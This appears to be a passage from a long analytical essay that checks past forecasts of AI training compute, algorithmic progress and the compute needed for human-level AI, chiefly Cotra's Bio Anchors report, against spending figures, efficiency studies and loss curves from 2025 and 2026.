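Nesov, a careful outside estimator, had guessed 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP for the Opus 4 series. After the disclosure he considered a figure about four times lower, and cut his estimate of the hardware from the equivalent of 50,000 H100s to about 25,000. That is an error of roughly 0.3 to 0.6 OOM. He now expects about 1.5 × 10²⁷ FLOP for a larger pretraining run that Anthropic has postponed to January 2027. At late-2025 prices this run would cost between $375 million and $1.5 billion. If he is right, Cotra's billion-dollar run may arrive about two years late, and the 2018 trend would have reached this size more than five years earlier.

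This also weakens the evidence for the later part of the measured trend. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) had already noted that data on closed models had been thin since early 2025. Fivefold annual growth is well supported for the first few years after 2020, but for 2025 and 2026 it depends on the kind of estimate that Kaplan says was too high. If recent training runs grew more slowly, better algorithms would account for more of the recent progress.

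Governments rely on such estimates too. Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, forecast that between 103 and 306 models would exceed 10²⁵ FLOP, the threshold in the EU's AI Act, by the end of 2028. If developers get the same results with less compute, fewer models will cross any given threshold. McCandlish said that a threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP alone would miss some strong models. Anthropic has proposed 10²⁵ since June 2026, although this would probably cover more of its own models than of most competitors'.

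### Where the money went

This does not mean that AI companies have spent less than expected. *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* (You, 2026) reports that Anthropic spent $433 million on computing in 2023 and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone. OpenAI's president has testified that the company would spend $50 billion on compute in 2026, about three times as much as in 2025. The largest cloud companies are on course for $770 billion of capital spending in 2026 and more than $1 trillion in 2027, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026).

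Carey's limits look very low next to these sums. OpenAI's bill for 2026 is two and a half times what he thought a company could spend on one experiment. Total capital spending on AI is close to $1 trillion a year, or about 3% of US GDP, while his limit for a government was 1%. In 2018, Amodei and Hernandez cited the world hardware budget, also $1 trillion, as a limit that was still far away.

Very little of the money goes into a single training run. At half its rated speed, an H100 does about 5 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second, so a run of 10²⁶ FLOP would take about 26,000 H100s for three months. Anthropic probably had the equivalent of more than a million H100s at the end of 2025, so training a typical Claude model probably takes less than 3% of the company's chips for three months.

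Anthropic's accounts support the same conclusion. *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (Downing 2026) reports a compute bill of $8.9 billion for the first half of 2026. Less than a third of this went on serving customers, and most of the rest went on research and development. A training run of 10²⁶ FLOP on rented chips costs about $100 million, or around 2% of the research and development spending.

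Much of the rest pays for experiments, because researchers need chips to find out which of their ideas for better training methods work. *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (Tadepalli, 2026) models software progress as proportional to research labour to the power 0.55 times research compute to the power 0.45. Under that model, a lab that doubles its research compute without adding any staff gets 37% more progress. The exponents are only one analyst's guess, but they show why a lab might prefer many small experiments to one enormous run.

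Reinforcement learning gave labs another reason to wait. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* reports that companies found they could use it to improve a model that had already been pretrained. For a time, the gains were comparable to those of a bigger model at a tiny fraction of the cost. GPT-4.5, for example, did better in pretraining than OpenAI's reasoning model o3 but scored 137 on Anthropic's internal capability index, against 149 for o3, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026). The companies were also short of chips. Epoch AI's *AI scaling* notes that demand for tokens, the pieces of text that models read and write, appears to be growing much faster than the capacity to supply them. Chips used to serve customers are unavailable for training.

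If a lab's total compute grows fourfold in a year while the share used for its largest run falls from 8% to 2%, that run does not grow. Davidson expected his version of this share to rise. Cotra considered the ratio too, estimating a company's spending on a whole project and then how much of it would go into the final run. But both treated growing budgets as a reason to expect bigger runs. Sarma and colleagues list capital investment among the inputs with real predictive signal. It has predicted the number of chips the industry would own well, but has been a poor guide to how many would be used on one model.

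### Money, electricity and text

Some forecasters now expect growth in total compute to slow as well. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic together held 15% to 20% of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025. They can grow faster than the industry for a while by taking a larger share. If they quadruple their compute each year while the world's triples, a 20% share would double in two and a half years and reach about 80% within five. After that, growing fourfold a year would require the industry to more than double its capital spending every year, starting from about $1 trillion. Epoch thinks this is only possible if AI speeds up the whole economy.

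Growth already shows signs of slowing. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* puts growth in the computing power of newly sold chips at about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from the surge of 2023. Such a slowdown wouldn't stop progress, because even a constant budget adds chips every year and the chips keep improving. Single runs could also keep growing, because they use only a small share of total computing power. A lab could make its largest run ten times bigger next year by moving chips away from experiments and customers, if it thought the result justified doing so.

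Electricity has so far constrained companies more than individual training runs. OpenAI's data-centre capacity grew from 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023 to 1.9 at the end of 2025, and the company expects more than 10 in 2027. Epoch AI finds that builders can finish a gigawatt site in about two years. A 10²⁶-FLOP run spread over three months draws only about 30 megawatts. In 2024 Epoch AI judged that power and chip supply would allow a run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP by 2030. If Nesov is right about the January run, reaching that size in time would take growth of about 3.4-fold a year from now on, slower than the fivefold trend. A run of that size is still quite feasible in principle, but it depends on companies wanting one.

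Researchers have already pushed back their forecasts of when training text will run out. In 2022 Pablo Villalobos and colleagues at Epoch AI expected developers to exhaust the stock of high-quality text before 2026. Their 2024 forecast covered all public text written by people and put the date between 2026 and 2032. Filtered web pages had turned out to work well for training, and developers could use the same text several times. Reinforcement learning has since eased the limit further, because a model can learn from its own graded attempts at a task.

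Anthropic postponed the run voluntarily, as part of its effort to slow the most advanced AI development, and neither Carey nor Cotra modelled this kind of limit. In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that labs set themselves common limits based partly on pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text. Labs would not cross a limit until they could better understand and monitor what their models do. Kaplan welcomed the idea of shared measures but saw drawbacks in relying on loss. If labs adopt such limits, the size of the next training run will depend on safety policy as well as budgets, and past spending will predict it less well.

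## Was algorithmic progress underestimated?

If a developer can train a state-of-the-art model with fewer than 10²⁶ FLOP, much of the model's performance must come from better methods. Cotra assumed that better methods would halve the compute needed for a transformative model every two to three years, or 0.10 to 0.15 orders of magnitude a year. Almost every later measurement is higher. But the measurements range from a 1.6-fold gain a year to a sixtyfold one, so the size of her error depends on which of them measures the quantity her model needed.

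### A 44-fold gain in seven years

In 2020 the best evidence on algorithmic progress came from image recognition. In *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, Hernandez and Brown (2020) measured how much compute later designs needed to match AlexNet, the 2012 image classifier. The target was 79.1% top-5 accuracy on ImageNet, meaning the correct label was among the network's five best guesses for 79.1% of the pictures. They retrained the later designs, mostly from public code. For each design, they calculated the compute used to reach the target by multiplying the FLOP per picture by the number of pictures in the training set and the number of passes through the set.

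EfficientNet, a 2019 design, matched AlexNet's accuracy with 22 times fewer passes over the training data and half as many FLOP per pass, so it needed 44 times less compute. Passes and FLOP per pass didn't always fall together. GoogLeNet needed 11 times fewer passes but more than twice as many FLOP in each, so it needed only 4.3 times less compute. A 44-fold gain over seven years means the compute required halved about every 16 months, an improvement of 0.23 OOM a year. Moore's law at its original pace would have given an 11-fold gain over the same period.

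The result depends on some training choices. Changing how quickly the networks' learning rate declined often raised the measured efficiency two- to fourfold. AlexNet had also nearly reached its final accuracy after 62 of its 90 passes through the training data, and if its makers had stopped there, the gain would have been 30-fold. This matters little over seven years, because a 30-fold gain still means the compute needed halved every 17 months.

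Hernandez and Brown worried more that their figure was too low. Their measurement starts with AlexNet, the first network to reach the required accuracy, so it leaves out the progress that AlexNet itself represented. Scaling up older image-recognition methods to the same accuracy would have taken vastly more compute, and the 44-fold figure includes none of that reduction. They thought new capabilities were probably a larger part of progress than the efficiency gains they could observe. They also found faster gains in translation, where a new design called the transformer used 61 times less compute to beat a system from three years earlier, a gain of nearly fourfold a year.

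Cotra started with a halving time of 16 months and a warning that the true one was probably shorter, but she lengthened it. She reasoned that image classification was a favourable case because researchers can train a classifier cheaply and see at once whether a change helped. They couldn't do that with a transformative model, so they would have to improve their methods on smaller tasks and hope that the gains carried over.

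She also said she had spent less time thinking about this part of her model than about the other three main parts. She guessed that algorithms would improve at the same rate as hardware, for which she forecast a doubling every two and a half years. That guess was reasonable given a 2013 survey by Grace, cited by Hernandez and Brown, which covered chess, Go, physics simulation and other fields and found algorithmic gains 50% to 100% as large as the gains from hardware. But the one direct measurement of neural networks pointed to faster algorithmic progress.

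The XPT question was narrower still, because it covered only ImageNet. By 2022 the most important developers were working on language models, so a forecaster could have been exactly right about ImageNet and learned almost nothing about GPT-4's efficiency.

### Later measurements

The first large study of language models was Epoch AI's *Algorithmic progress in language models*, published in 2024. It covers 231 models from 2012 to 2023, and for each one it has the training compute and the log-perplexity, which is another name for the pretraining loss. Retraining all of them to a common standard would have cost too much. Instead, as *Algorithmic progress in language models* explains, the researchers started from a scaling law:

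> L = E + A / N^α + B / D^β

L is the loss, N is the number of parameters and D is the amount of training data. E is the error that no model can remove, because text is partly unpredictable. The other two terms are the error from having a finite model and finite data. The researchers assumed that better algorithms make a model behave as if it had more parameters and data, and estimated the yearly growth in this effect that best fit the measured losses. They found that the compute needed for a given loss halved about every 8 months, with a range of 5 to 14 months, which is nearly a threefold gain a year. They looked only at pretraining, and their benchmark data were noisy.

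People don't use a model for its loss, however, and later training can make a model much more useful without lowering the loss. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, therefore measured efficiency with test scores. No single test works for long, because early models score close to zero and later ones close to 100%. So they fitted one formula to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks:

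> score = σ(slope × (capability of the model − difficulty of the benchmark))

The function σ turns any number into a score between 0% and 100%, and gives 50% when capability equals difficulty. On a benchmark with a difficulty of 2.0 and a slope of 1, GPT-4, with a capability of 1.60, should score about 40%, and GPT-5, at 2.65, about 66%. Epoch AI uses the same method for its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), a single score for comparing models over time. Putting all the models on one scale lets researchers compare the training compute needed to reach a given capability in different years, and they found that this compute fell by a factor of about six each year.

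This is about twice the rate from the 2024 study, which is not surprising because test scores reflect reinforcement learning and better data as well as pretraining. *What's going on with AI progress and trends* (2025) makes a similar split for the previous two or three years, based on judgment. It estimates that the gain in pretraining loss alone was somewhat under threefold a year, while the gain on tasks people care about, such as software engineering, was about 4.5-fold, and it considers higher figures plausible. Developers had shifted some of their attention away from loss.

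The highest estimate comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit concerned with the dangers of AI. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, from December 2025, combines Epoch AI's estimates of training compute with scores from the Intelligence Index of the testing company Artificial Analysis. For each level of the index, it draws a line through the models that reached that level with less compute than any earlier model, and the slope gives the yearly fall in compute. The slopes differ between levels, and combining them in different ways gives 16-fold to 60-fold a year. The top figure is a weighted average of 1.76 orders of magnitude a year, with weights that the author chose by judgment.

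The main reason not to put this number into a forecast like Cotra's is that developers catching up with the frontier can train their models on text written by stronger ones, a practice known as distillation. The compute that went into the stronger model is not counted in the smaller model's total. The first developer to reach a new level of capability has no stronger model to learn from, and Cotra's forecast is about the compute that developer needs.

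The method also favours models whose compute has been underestimated. Outsiders have to estimate the compute behind many of these models, and an estimate that is too low makes a model more likely to look like a record holder. As more models come out, the lowest estimate tends to fall even if no method improves. Developers of small models can also aim their training at the tests in a well-known index. The figure is still the right starting point for estimating how soon a cheap copy of today's best model will appear, because that is a question about catching up.

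### Algorithms that work better in bigger runs

All of these estimates treat an algorithm's gain as fixed, but many past improvements were scale-dependent. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* defines a scale-dependent algorithm as one that lowers pretraining loss more, relative to earlier methods, in larger training runs.

Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, illustrates this with invented numbers for "mixture of experts", a design that uses only part of the model for each piece of text. Suppose it gives a 1.1-fold gain in a run of 10²⁰ FLOP and a fourfold gain in a run of 10²⁵. Researchers who try it in the smaller run will record a 10% improvement. If they reassess it after their runs have grown 100,000-fold, they will record a fourfold improvement from the same algorithm.

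This is a problem for the formula behind effective compute, which assumes that compute and efficiency simply multiply. In Davidson's example, a developer who moves from the old design at 10²⁰ FLOP to the new one at 10²⁵ gains a factor of 400,000 in effective compute. If you change the design first and then enlarge the run, the design contributes a factor of 1.1 and the compute about 364,000. If you enlarge the run first, the compute contributes 100,000 and the design contributes four. Both calculations are correct, so the contribution from algorithms is 0.04 OOM or 0.6 OOM depending on the order, and errors in the inputs no longer simply add, even in OOMs.

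Epoch AI's estimated rate of algorithmic progress implies that algorithms made training about 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023. For *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), Gundlach and colleagues removed important innovations of that period from small models, one at a time, and measured how much efficiency each had added. Together, these innovations explained less than a tenfold gain. Innovations the team had not tested, but for which other papers gave figures, explained less than another factor of ten, which leaves most of the 22,000-fold gain unexplained.

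They traced much of the rest to the switch from the LSTM, an older kind of network that reads text one step at a time, to the transformer. When they trained both at several sizes, the transformer's advantage grew with compute, while many other innovations gave about the same gain at every size. They extrapolated the transformer's advantage to the scale of modern runs and could account for a gain of about 6,900-fold, most of it from this switch. Without the effect of scale, the gain is about a hundredfold over eleven years, or only about 1.5-fold a year.

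Records from the NanoGPT contest, a public competition to train a small language model to a fixed loss in the shortest time, give almost the same number. *Measuring the dark energy of AI progress* uses them to estimate a gain of about 1.6-fold a year at fixed data and size. Most of the time saved came from using fewer FLOP rather than from faster software.

The contest keeps the training data fixed, as Hernandez and Brown did. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, let the data change too. They took a published model recipe and a public text dataset from each year from 2019 to 2025, then trained models on different combinations of the two. The models had learned from different texts, so their losses were not comparable, and Patel and Han scored them on ten fairly easy tests instead. In runs of 10¹⁹ FLOP, newer data improved efficiency 12-fold and newer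 recipes improved it 3.7-fold.

If the two gains multiply, the total is about 44-fold over six years, or 1.9-fold a year. The match with Hernandez and Brown's 44-fold figure is a coincidence. The recipes alone improved by only about 1.25-fold a year, close to the slow end of Cotra's range. So her forecast was roughly right for better model designs tested in small runs, but too low for nearly everything else that lowers the compute needed.

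The transformer, the most important change of the period, was worth far more in large runs than in small ones. This also contradicts her main argument, that gains would shrink on the way from small, easy tasks to the enormous runs a transformative model would need, although some gains did come mainly from small tasks. An estimate from runs of 10¹⁹ FLOP leaves out most of the transformer's benefit, and her model was about runs many orders of magnitude larger.

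The effect can also make past rates too optimistic as a guide to the future, because scale-dependent algorithms stop providing extra gains if a developer's compute stops growing. The distortion is larger when an estimate covers a longer period, since compute grows much more in a decade than in a year. Davidson gives a one-year example, again with invented numbers. A company trains a model with 10²⁵ FLOP in 2025 and another with 3 × 10²⁵ in 2026, and the 2025 methods would have needed 10²⁶ FLOP to match the newer model. The gain looks like 3.3-fold. But if the company uses the 2026 methods in a run of only 10²⁵ FLOP, the 2025 methods might need 2.5 × 10²⁵ to match that, a 2.5-fold gain. He guesses that companies measure efficiency over short periods like this and that the distortion is therefore small. The 2024 study covered eleven years, over which the distortion was large.

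### How far off was Cotra?

The table shows how much each estimate would change her forecast. The last column assumes she used a halving time of 2.5 years, the middle of her range, which gives a gain of 0.6 OOM over five years.

| Estimate | What it covers | Gain per year | OOMs a year | Cotra's shortfall after five years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Measuring the dark energy of AI progress* | small language model, fixed data and size | 1.6× | 0.20 | 0.4 OOM |
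| Hernandez and Brown | image classification, fixed data | 1.7× | 0.23 | 0.5 OOM |
| Patel and Han | small language models, data included | 1.9× | 0.27 | 0.8 OOM |
| Epoch AI, 2024 | pretraining of language models | 2.8× | 0.45 | 1.7 OOMs |
| *What's going on with AI progress and trends* | all training, by judgment | 4.5× | 0.65 | 2.7 OOMs |
| Ho and colleagues | test scores, all training | 6× | 0.78 | 3.3 OOMs |
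| MIRI | catching up with existing models | 16× to 60× | 1.2 to 1.8 | 5.4 to 8.3 OOMs |

The estimates between 2.8-fold and sixfold suit Cotra's model best because they include large runs. The 2.8-fold estimate leaves out everything after pretraining, which has been a large part of progress since 2024. The sixfold estimate depends on benchmarks that developers can optimize for, and probably overstates progress on the broad range of work she had in mind. With either estimate, her forecast was too low by roughly two to three orders of magnitude after five years.

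Only about half an OOM of the gap comes from her decision to lengthen the halving time. If she had used the 16-month halving time unadjusted, she would still have been more than one OOM below the 2024 estimate. The larger mistake was treating image classification as a guide to language models. She could have avoided part of it, since the 2020 paper already showed a 61-fold gain in translation, but one comparison between two systems was weak evidence for a forecast that ran to 2100.

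Recent disclosures make the error look larger, if anything. The two highest estimates depend on outsiders' figures for training compute. Kaplan's statement about Claude suggests that those figures may be three times too high for recent models and about right for older ones. If so, the true gain over a three-year period is higher by about 0.16 OOM a year, which would raise the sixfold annual rate to almost ninefold. Kaplan also writes that algorithmic progress has dominated the growth in capabilities in recent years.

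Her argument about feedback could still turn out to be right for transformative AI itself. Nobody has trained such a model, so nobody knows how much the compute needed to train one has fallen since 2020. Researchers can only measure the compute needed for tasks that models already do, and methods that reduce it may help less with the abilities that models still lack. But it is hard to give this possibility much weight after six years of gains on the measurable tasks at several times the rate she expected.

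### The loss curves of 2026

The newest evidence seems to show a sudden acceleration. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) reports the log-perplexity of OpenAI's models back to GPT-3.5.

*Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (Raschka, 2026) explains how to compute log-perplexity. As a model reads a text, it gives a probability to each possible next token. Each token in the text is scored by the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave it, so a probability of 50% gives 0.69 and 90% gives 0.11. The log-perplexity is the average of these scores over all the tokens in the text.

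OpenAI tested 13 models on code from its own codebase that it had kept out of their training. At METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, Cotra (who also built Bio Anchors) and Denain fitted two straight lines to the results in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (2026). Log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, 7.1 times as fast. This means the typical probability that a model gave to the correct token rose by about 2% a year before the break and about 17% a year after it. The ratio depends on how the lines are drawn, and METR puts it between four and ten, according to the Swedish technology site Techkoll (*METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten*, 2026).

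A loss curve isn't enough to establish that algorithmic progress has become seven times as fast. The first difficulty is converting loss into effective compute. Under the scaling law above, part of the loss is unavoidable, and OpenAI hasn't said how much. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model's loss is 0.50 and each tenfold increase in effective compute removes a fifth of the avoidable part. If 0.20 of the loss is unavoidable, reducing the loss by 0.06 takes one OOM more effective compute. If 0.35 is unavoidable, the same reduction takes 2.3 OOMs.

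Effective compute alone is not enough to tell how much of a gain came from better algorithms. A developer gets the same tenfold gain from a run ten times as large with the old methods, a run of the same size with methods ten times as efficient, or a combination of the two. Loss can even stay the same while algorithms improve quickly. If a developer makes its methods three times as efficient and trains the next model with a third of the compute, the two models will have the same loss.

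Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) points out that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 had nearly the same loss despite being almost three years apart, and concludes that OpenAI's progress in that period came almost entirely from post-training and reasoning. That may be so, but the similar losses are also compatible with large gains in pretraining efficiency that OpenAI used to make its models cheaper.

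In *gw's Shortform*, LessWrong user gw (2026) suggests a simple explanation for the break. OpenAI failed to scale up its pretraining for about two years, while its researchers kept finding better methods and the company kept acquiring chips. Once it solved its problems, it combined two years of research in a model codenamed Spud, which came out at about the time of the break. Larger runs followed within months. On this account, the steep part of the curve reflects a backlog of research, so the earlier rate should be compared with the average over the whole period since GPT-3.5. On average, the loss fell by between 0.04 and 0.05 a year over that period, only about twice the earlier rate. Gw doesn't claim to know that this happened, but thinks that any more exciting explanation, such as AI having begun to speed up the research, has to beat it.

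Anthropic's loss curve gives gw's account some support. Techkoll reports that Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, but less clearly than OpenAI's. It says METR thinks this may be partly because Anthropic's loss had kept falling before 2026, while OpenAI's was fairly flat. You would expect that difference if OpenAI was catching up on delayed work. But the two companies used different test data, so you can't compare their curves directly.

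Some of the curve's shape may also come from how it was measured. The philosopher Toby Ord has suggested that the shape is an artefact, and OpenAI admits that it had only a small amount of test data. Newer models have probably seen more code in training, which would help them on a code test. OpenAI also changed how it splits text into tokens between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. If the new tokens are longer, each one is harder to predict, and the loss per token rises even if the model is no worse. If OpenAI did not correct for this, the flat part of the curve could hide some real progress.

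In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov tested the worry about code on 19 open-weight reasoning models. He measured their loss on web pages, code and other text, adjusted for their different tokens, and found that the choice of text made little difference. Among models with equal loss, the ECI score still rose by 6.9 points a year, compared with 13.3 for the best open models overall. About half of the progress therefore came from outside pretraining, where a loss curve would miss it. He is unsure whether this holds for closed models.

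OpenAI's models support the same conclusion. According to Techkoll, neither ECI nor METR's own capability index shows a break in early 2026 like the one in the loss. Three METR researchers have suggested that models differ in how well they use extra output tokens, the text a model writes while working on a problem. Getting better at this can raise test scores while hardly changing the loss, so scores could have risen steadily while the loss first stalled and then dropped. Kaplan reports something similar at Anthropic, where large-scale reinforcement learning raised ECI a lot but barely changed the loss.

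These curves are not a reliable measure of Cotra's underestimate, which, judged by them, would look small until 2025 and huge in 2026. Raschka would like to see OpenAI's plot with training FLOP instead of dates on the horizontal axis. If a newer model had a lower loss than an older one at the same FLOP, the difference would have to come from better methods or data, and the rest of the fall in loss would come from compute.

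## Did forecasts get the compute needed for human-level AI wrong?

A forecast of human-level AI has to estimate both a starting compute requirement and how much gains in algorithmic efficiency will reduce it. For the starting requirement, Cotra estimated the compute needed to train a transformative model with 2020 methods. Her anchors ranged from 10²⁸ to 10⁴¹ FLOP, and six years later people still disagree about whether those numbers are meaningful.

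### The anchors and their weights

The lifetime anchor assumes that the brain performs about 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, which comes to 10²⁴ FLOP over the billion seconds between birth and age 32. Cotra thought this was far too low because AI learns less efficiently than people do. GPT-3 was trained on about a hundred human lifetimes' worth of text and was still much less useful than a person at nearly every job that involves language. She raised the estimate by three orders of magnitude, and it rose by about one more when she gave less probability to amounts of compute that developers could already afford.

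For the evolution anchor, Cotra assumed that about 10²¹ creatures were alive at any time and that their nervous systems performed about 10,000 FLOP/s on average, like that of a nematode, a tiny worm. Over the 10¹⁶ seconds since the first neurons, this comes to 10⁴¹ FLOP. For the neural-network anchors, she assumed a model with about 3 × 10¹⁴ parameters that performs 10¹⁶ FLOP per subjective second, ten times her figure for the brain. For the genome anchor, she assumed the same speed but only 750 million parameters.

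| Anchor | Effective horizon | Median requirement, 2020 methods | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | none assumed | 10²⁸ FLOP | 5% |
| Neural network, short horizon | 1 second to 17 minutes | 10³¹ FLOP | 20% |
| Genome | 1 to 32 years | 3 × 10³³ FLOP | 10% |
| Neural network, medium horizon | 17 minutes to 12 days | 3 × 10³⁴ FLOP | 30% |
| Neural network, long horizon | 12 days to 32 years | 10³⁸ FLOP | 15% |
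| Evolution | none assumed | 10⁴¹ FLOP | 10% |
| All of these are too low | | higher still | 10% |

She chose the weights by judgment, giving 30% to the medium-horizon anchor, 35% to possibilities that require less compute, and 35% to possibilities that require more. The median of the whole mixture is therefore close to the medium-horizon median of 3 × 10³⁴ FLOP.

### Seconds or years

The effective horizon, H in Cotra's formula, depends on the task. Epoch AI suggests that for a model that answers true-or-false questions about a sentence, the horizon might be the length of the sentence. Moving from the short-horizon anchor to the long-horizon one lengthens the median horizon from 32 seconds to about a year and raises the compute requirement by six or seven orders of magnitude.

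Cotra took long horizons seriously because she thought a transformative model would have to learn new skills about as quickly as people do. Evolution selected for that ability over many generations, each lasting months or years, so selecting for it in a model might take equally long trials. But she also listed ways to avoid such long trials. People can reward behaviour they expect to help later, and a skill learned on short tasks may carry over to long ones. OpenAI's bot for the video game Dota played very well with a horizon of about two minutes, although a game lasts about twenty, because it was so good at fast combat that its mediocre strategy didn't matter much.

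Training usually mixes horizons, and the average, or effective, horizon is very sensitive to the mixture. In one of her examples, a fixed share of the training data goes to the skills with the shortest horizon, the same share of what is left goes to the next shortest, and so on up to 32 years. The effective horizon is 15 minutes if the share is 80% and 4.4 years if it is 20%, a difference that raises the compute requirement by five orders of magnitude.

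### Davidson's gap

Davidson's best guess was that AI able to readily do every cognitive task would take 10³⁶ FLOP to train with 2020 methods. "Readily" means that a business could profitably automate the task with less than a year of work. His estimated gap of four orders of magnitude implies about 10³² FLOP for AI that can do 20% of the tasks. Developers should reach this lower threshold first, so forecasters can check it earlier.

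He argued for a narrow gap by comparing humans with chimpanzees. Human brains are about three times as large, and people spend at most twice as long learning, yet people are far more capable. Developers who triple a model's size usually triple its data too, so a modest amount of extra compute might take AI from doing 20% of tasks to doing all of them.

But that comparison treats intelligence as a single scale, and AI is much better suited to some tasks than to others. It does well where training data is plentiful, where people can easily check the answers, or where the work rewards memory and constant attention. These advantages could take it past 20% long before it can do the rest. Davidson noted that language models looked likely to solve some benchmarks with four OOMs less compute than others, and he expected tasks across the economy to vary more than that. Software has most of these features,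 and much of the demand for AI has been for coding agents, which is consistent with a wide gap between the first 20% and the rest.

If the requirement for doing every task stays fixed, a wider gap also brings the final date forward, because AI starts helping with research earlier. In Davidson's model, shortening the time between the two thresholds by two years delays the second by three years.

### What existing models can show

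Nobody can measure how much compute human-level AI needs until someone builds it, but each larger training run that fails to produce it rules out some low values. Cotra adjusted for this in 2020 by giving no weight to amounts below 10²³ FLOP, the size of the run behind DeepMind's StarCraft program AlphaStar, and less weight to amounts up to 10²⁷. She reasoned that companies would already have paid for runs of these sizes if they could produce a transformative model. This removed about 30% of the lifetime anchor's probability and 10% of the short-horizon anchor's.

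The same adjustment for 2026 requires converting the compute of current models into 2020 terms. If the largest run used 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP, Nesov's working figure for Claude Fable 5, six years of algorithmic progress would multiply this by about 500 at 2.8-fold a year, or by about 47,000 at sixfold a year. That gives between 10²⁹ and 10³¹ effective FLOP, which is above the lifetime anchor's median and, at the upper end, level with the short-horizon anchor's. Cotra put 15% of her probability on the lifetime anchor and the lower half of the short-horizon anchor combined.

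Transformative AI has not arrived, which on its own is a reason to raise estimates of the compute it requires. What models can already do is a reason to lower those estimates, but is harder to quantify. In 2020, Cotra's framework implied that the largest models were much less capable than a mouse and only somewhat more capable than a bee. She didn't find this obviously inconsistent with the evidence, although GPT-3 could write passable English.

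METR's time horizon is a better measure. It is how long a task takes a person when a model succeeds at it half the time. Alexander wrote on Astral Codex Ten in 2026 that models' time horizons were in the range of hours and about to reach one day. By December the strongest models often finished software tasks that take a skilled person a day or more. Alexander concludes that the short-horizon anchor is ruled out, because models can already do most tasks that take people seconds, yet human-level AI isn't here.

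This confuses two kinds of horizon. METR's is the length of the task, while Cotra's is the amount of experience a model needs for each update in training. A model that learns by predicting the next word has a very short horizon in Cotra's sense, and models trained largely in this way can now do a day's programming. This suggests that skills learned in short steps carry over to long tasks, which makes the short-horizon anchor more plausible. Reinforcement learning weakens this evidence somewhat, because developers often use it to grade a whole attempt at a task, which takes much longer than predicting a word.

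Cotra's formula also gives the compute needed for lesser skills, which developers can test now. She estimated that training a model to learn an unfamiliar video game as quickly as a person does would take 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, or about $200 million at 2020 prices, assuming a horizon of one hour and a model somewhat smaller than a mouse's brain. The largest models of 2026 exceed that by nearly four orders of magnitude or more in effective compute. Comparing how quickly they and people learn new games would test the formula, though a poor result could simply mean that nobody had trained a model for this skill.

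Davidson's lower threshold, 10³² FLOP, is one to three orders of magnitude above current models, so on his best guess they should not yet be able to do 20% of cognitive tasks. But at the wide end of his range, a gap of eight orders of magnitude, the threshold would be 10²⁸ FLOP, and current models should already have passed it. AI companies' revenue can't show which estimate is right, because it reflects what businesses have automated, not what they readily could.

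### Do brains tell us anything about training runs?

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded MIRI, argued in 2021 that the anchors carry no information. A brain runs on about 20 watts, but nobody expects human-level AI to arrive when computers can draw 20 watts, because computers use energy differently from brains. He thought AI would use computation just as differently. The date depends on how much compute is available, how much researchers know, and how much compute AI needs at each level of knowledge. He thought only the first could be plotted on a graph.

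Moravec predicted in 1988 that human-level AI would arrive around 2010, when supercomputers would match his estimate of the brain's speed. Supercomputers reached that speed in 2008, but human-level AI had not arrived by 2010. Moravec had counted the compute needed to run a mind but not to train one. Cotra included training, but Yudkowsky expected that her forecast, like Moravec's, had left out something else.

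The comparison with watts goes too far, because increasing training compute predictably lowers loss, and no similar law relates a brain's power consumption to anything in AI. But scaling laws don't show how low the loss must be for human-level ability. The anchors were meant to fill that gap, and here Yudkowsky's objection still holds. Nothing since 2020 has shown that the FLOP used by a brain, or by worms over half a billion years of evolution, determine the FLOP in a successful training run.

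Holden Karnofsky of Open Philanthropy defended Cotra's report in *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors*, reading its estimate as a soft upper bound. He argued that by the time a developer can afford the brute-force approach, somebody will probably have used it or found a cheaper one, so the model would not be wrong just because a new method arrived first. He also thought Moravec's forecast was impressively good compared with the common view that human-level AI was nowhere near.

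Using the anchors as an upper bound is reasonable, but Cotra treated her result as a rough central estimate because she thought that obstacles such as missing data, safety testing and regulation might offset the routes that need less compute. Her estimate would therefore be wrong if it were too high, which would not be an error in an upper bound.

Alexander's main defence on Astral Codex Ten is that the extreme anchors cancel out. A critic on LessWrong compared this to an economist whose forecast of GDP growth includes a chance of the Second Coming and a chance that aliens arrive with advanced technology. The two might cancel, but nobody would trust the rest of the forecast. Averaging helps when the estimates are noisy measurements of the same thing or when one of them is likely to be right, but not when the method that produced them has no connection to the answer.

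The critic is right that the cancelling proves nothing, because Cotra put 35% on each side of the middle, and any two tails of equal weight would have left the median in about the same place. The medium-horizon anchor could still be right. That depends on its assumptions that a transformative model needs somewhat more computing power than a brain and learns from stretches of experience lasting hours or days.

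The choice of horizon changes the forecast by years, though Alexander also thinks it hardly matters when AI has twelve OOMs to cross. In the table of anchors, the short-horizon median is eight OOMs above the 10²³ FLOP of 2020's largest runs, and the long-horizon median is fifteen. Crossing the seven OOMs between them takes fourteen years if effective compute grows by half an OOM a year, and seven years if it grows by one OOM a year.

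### Did a new method arrive first?

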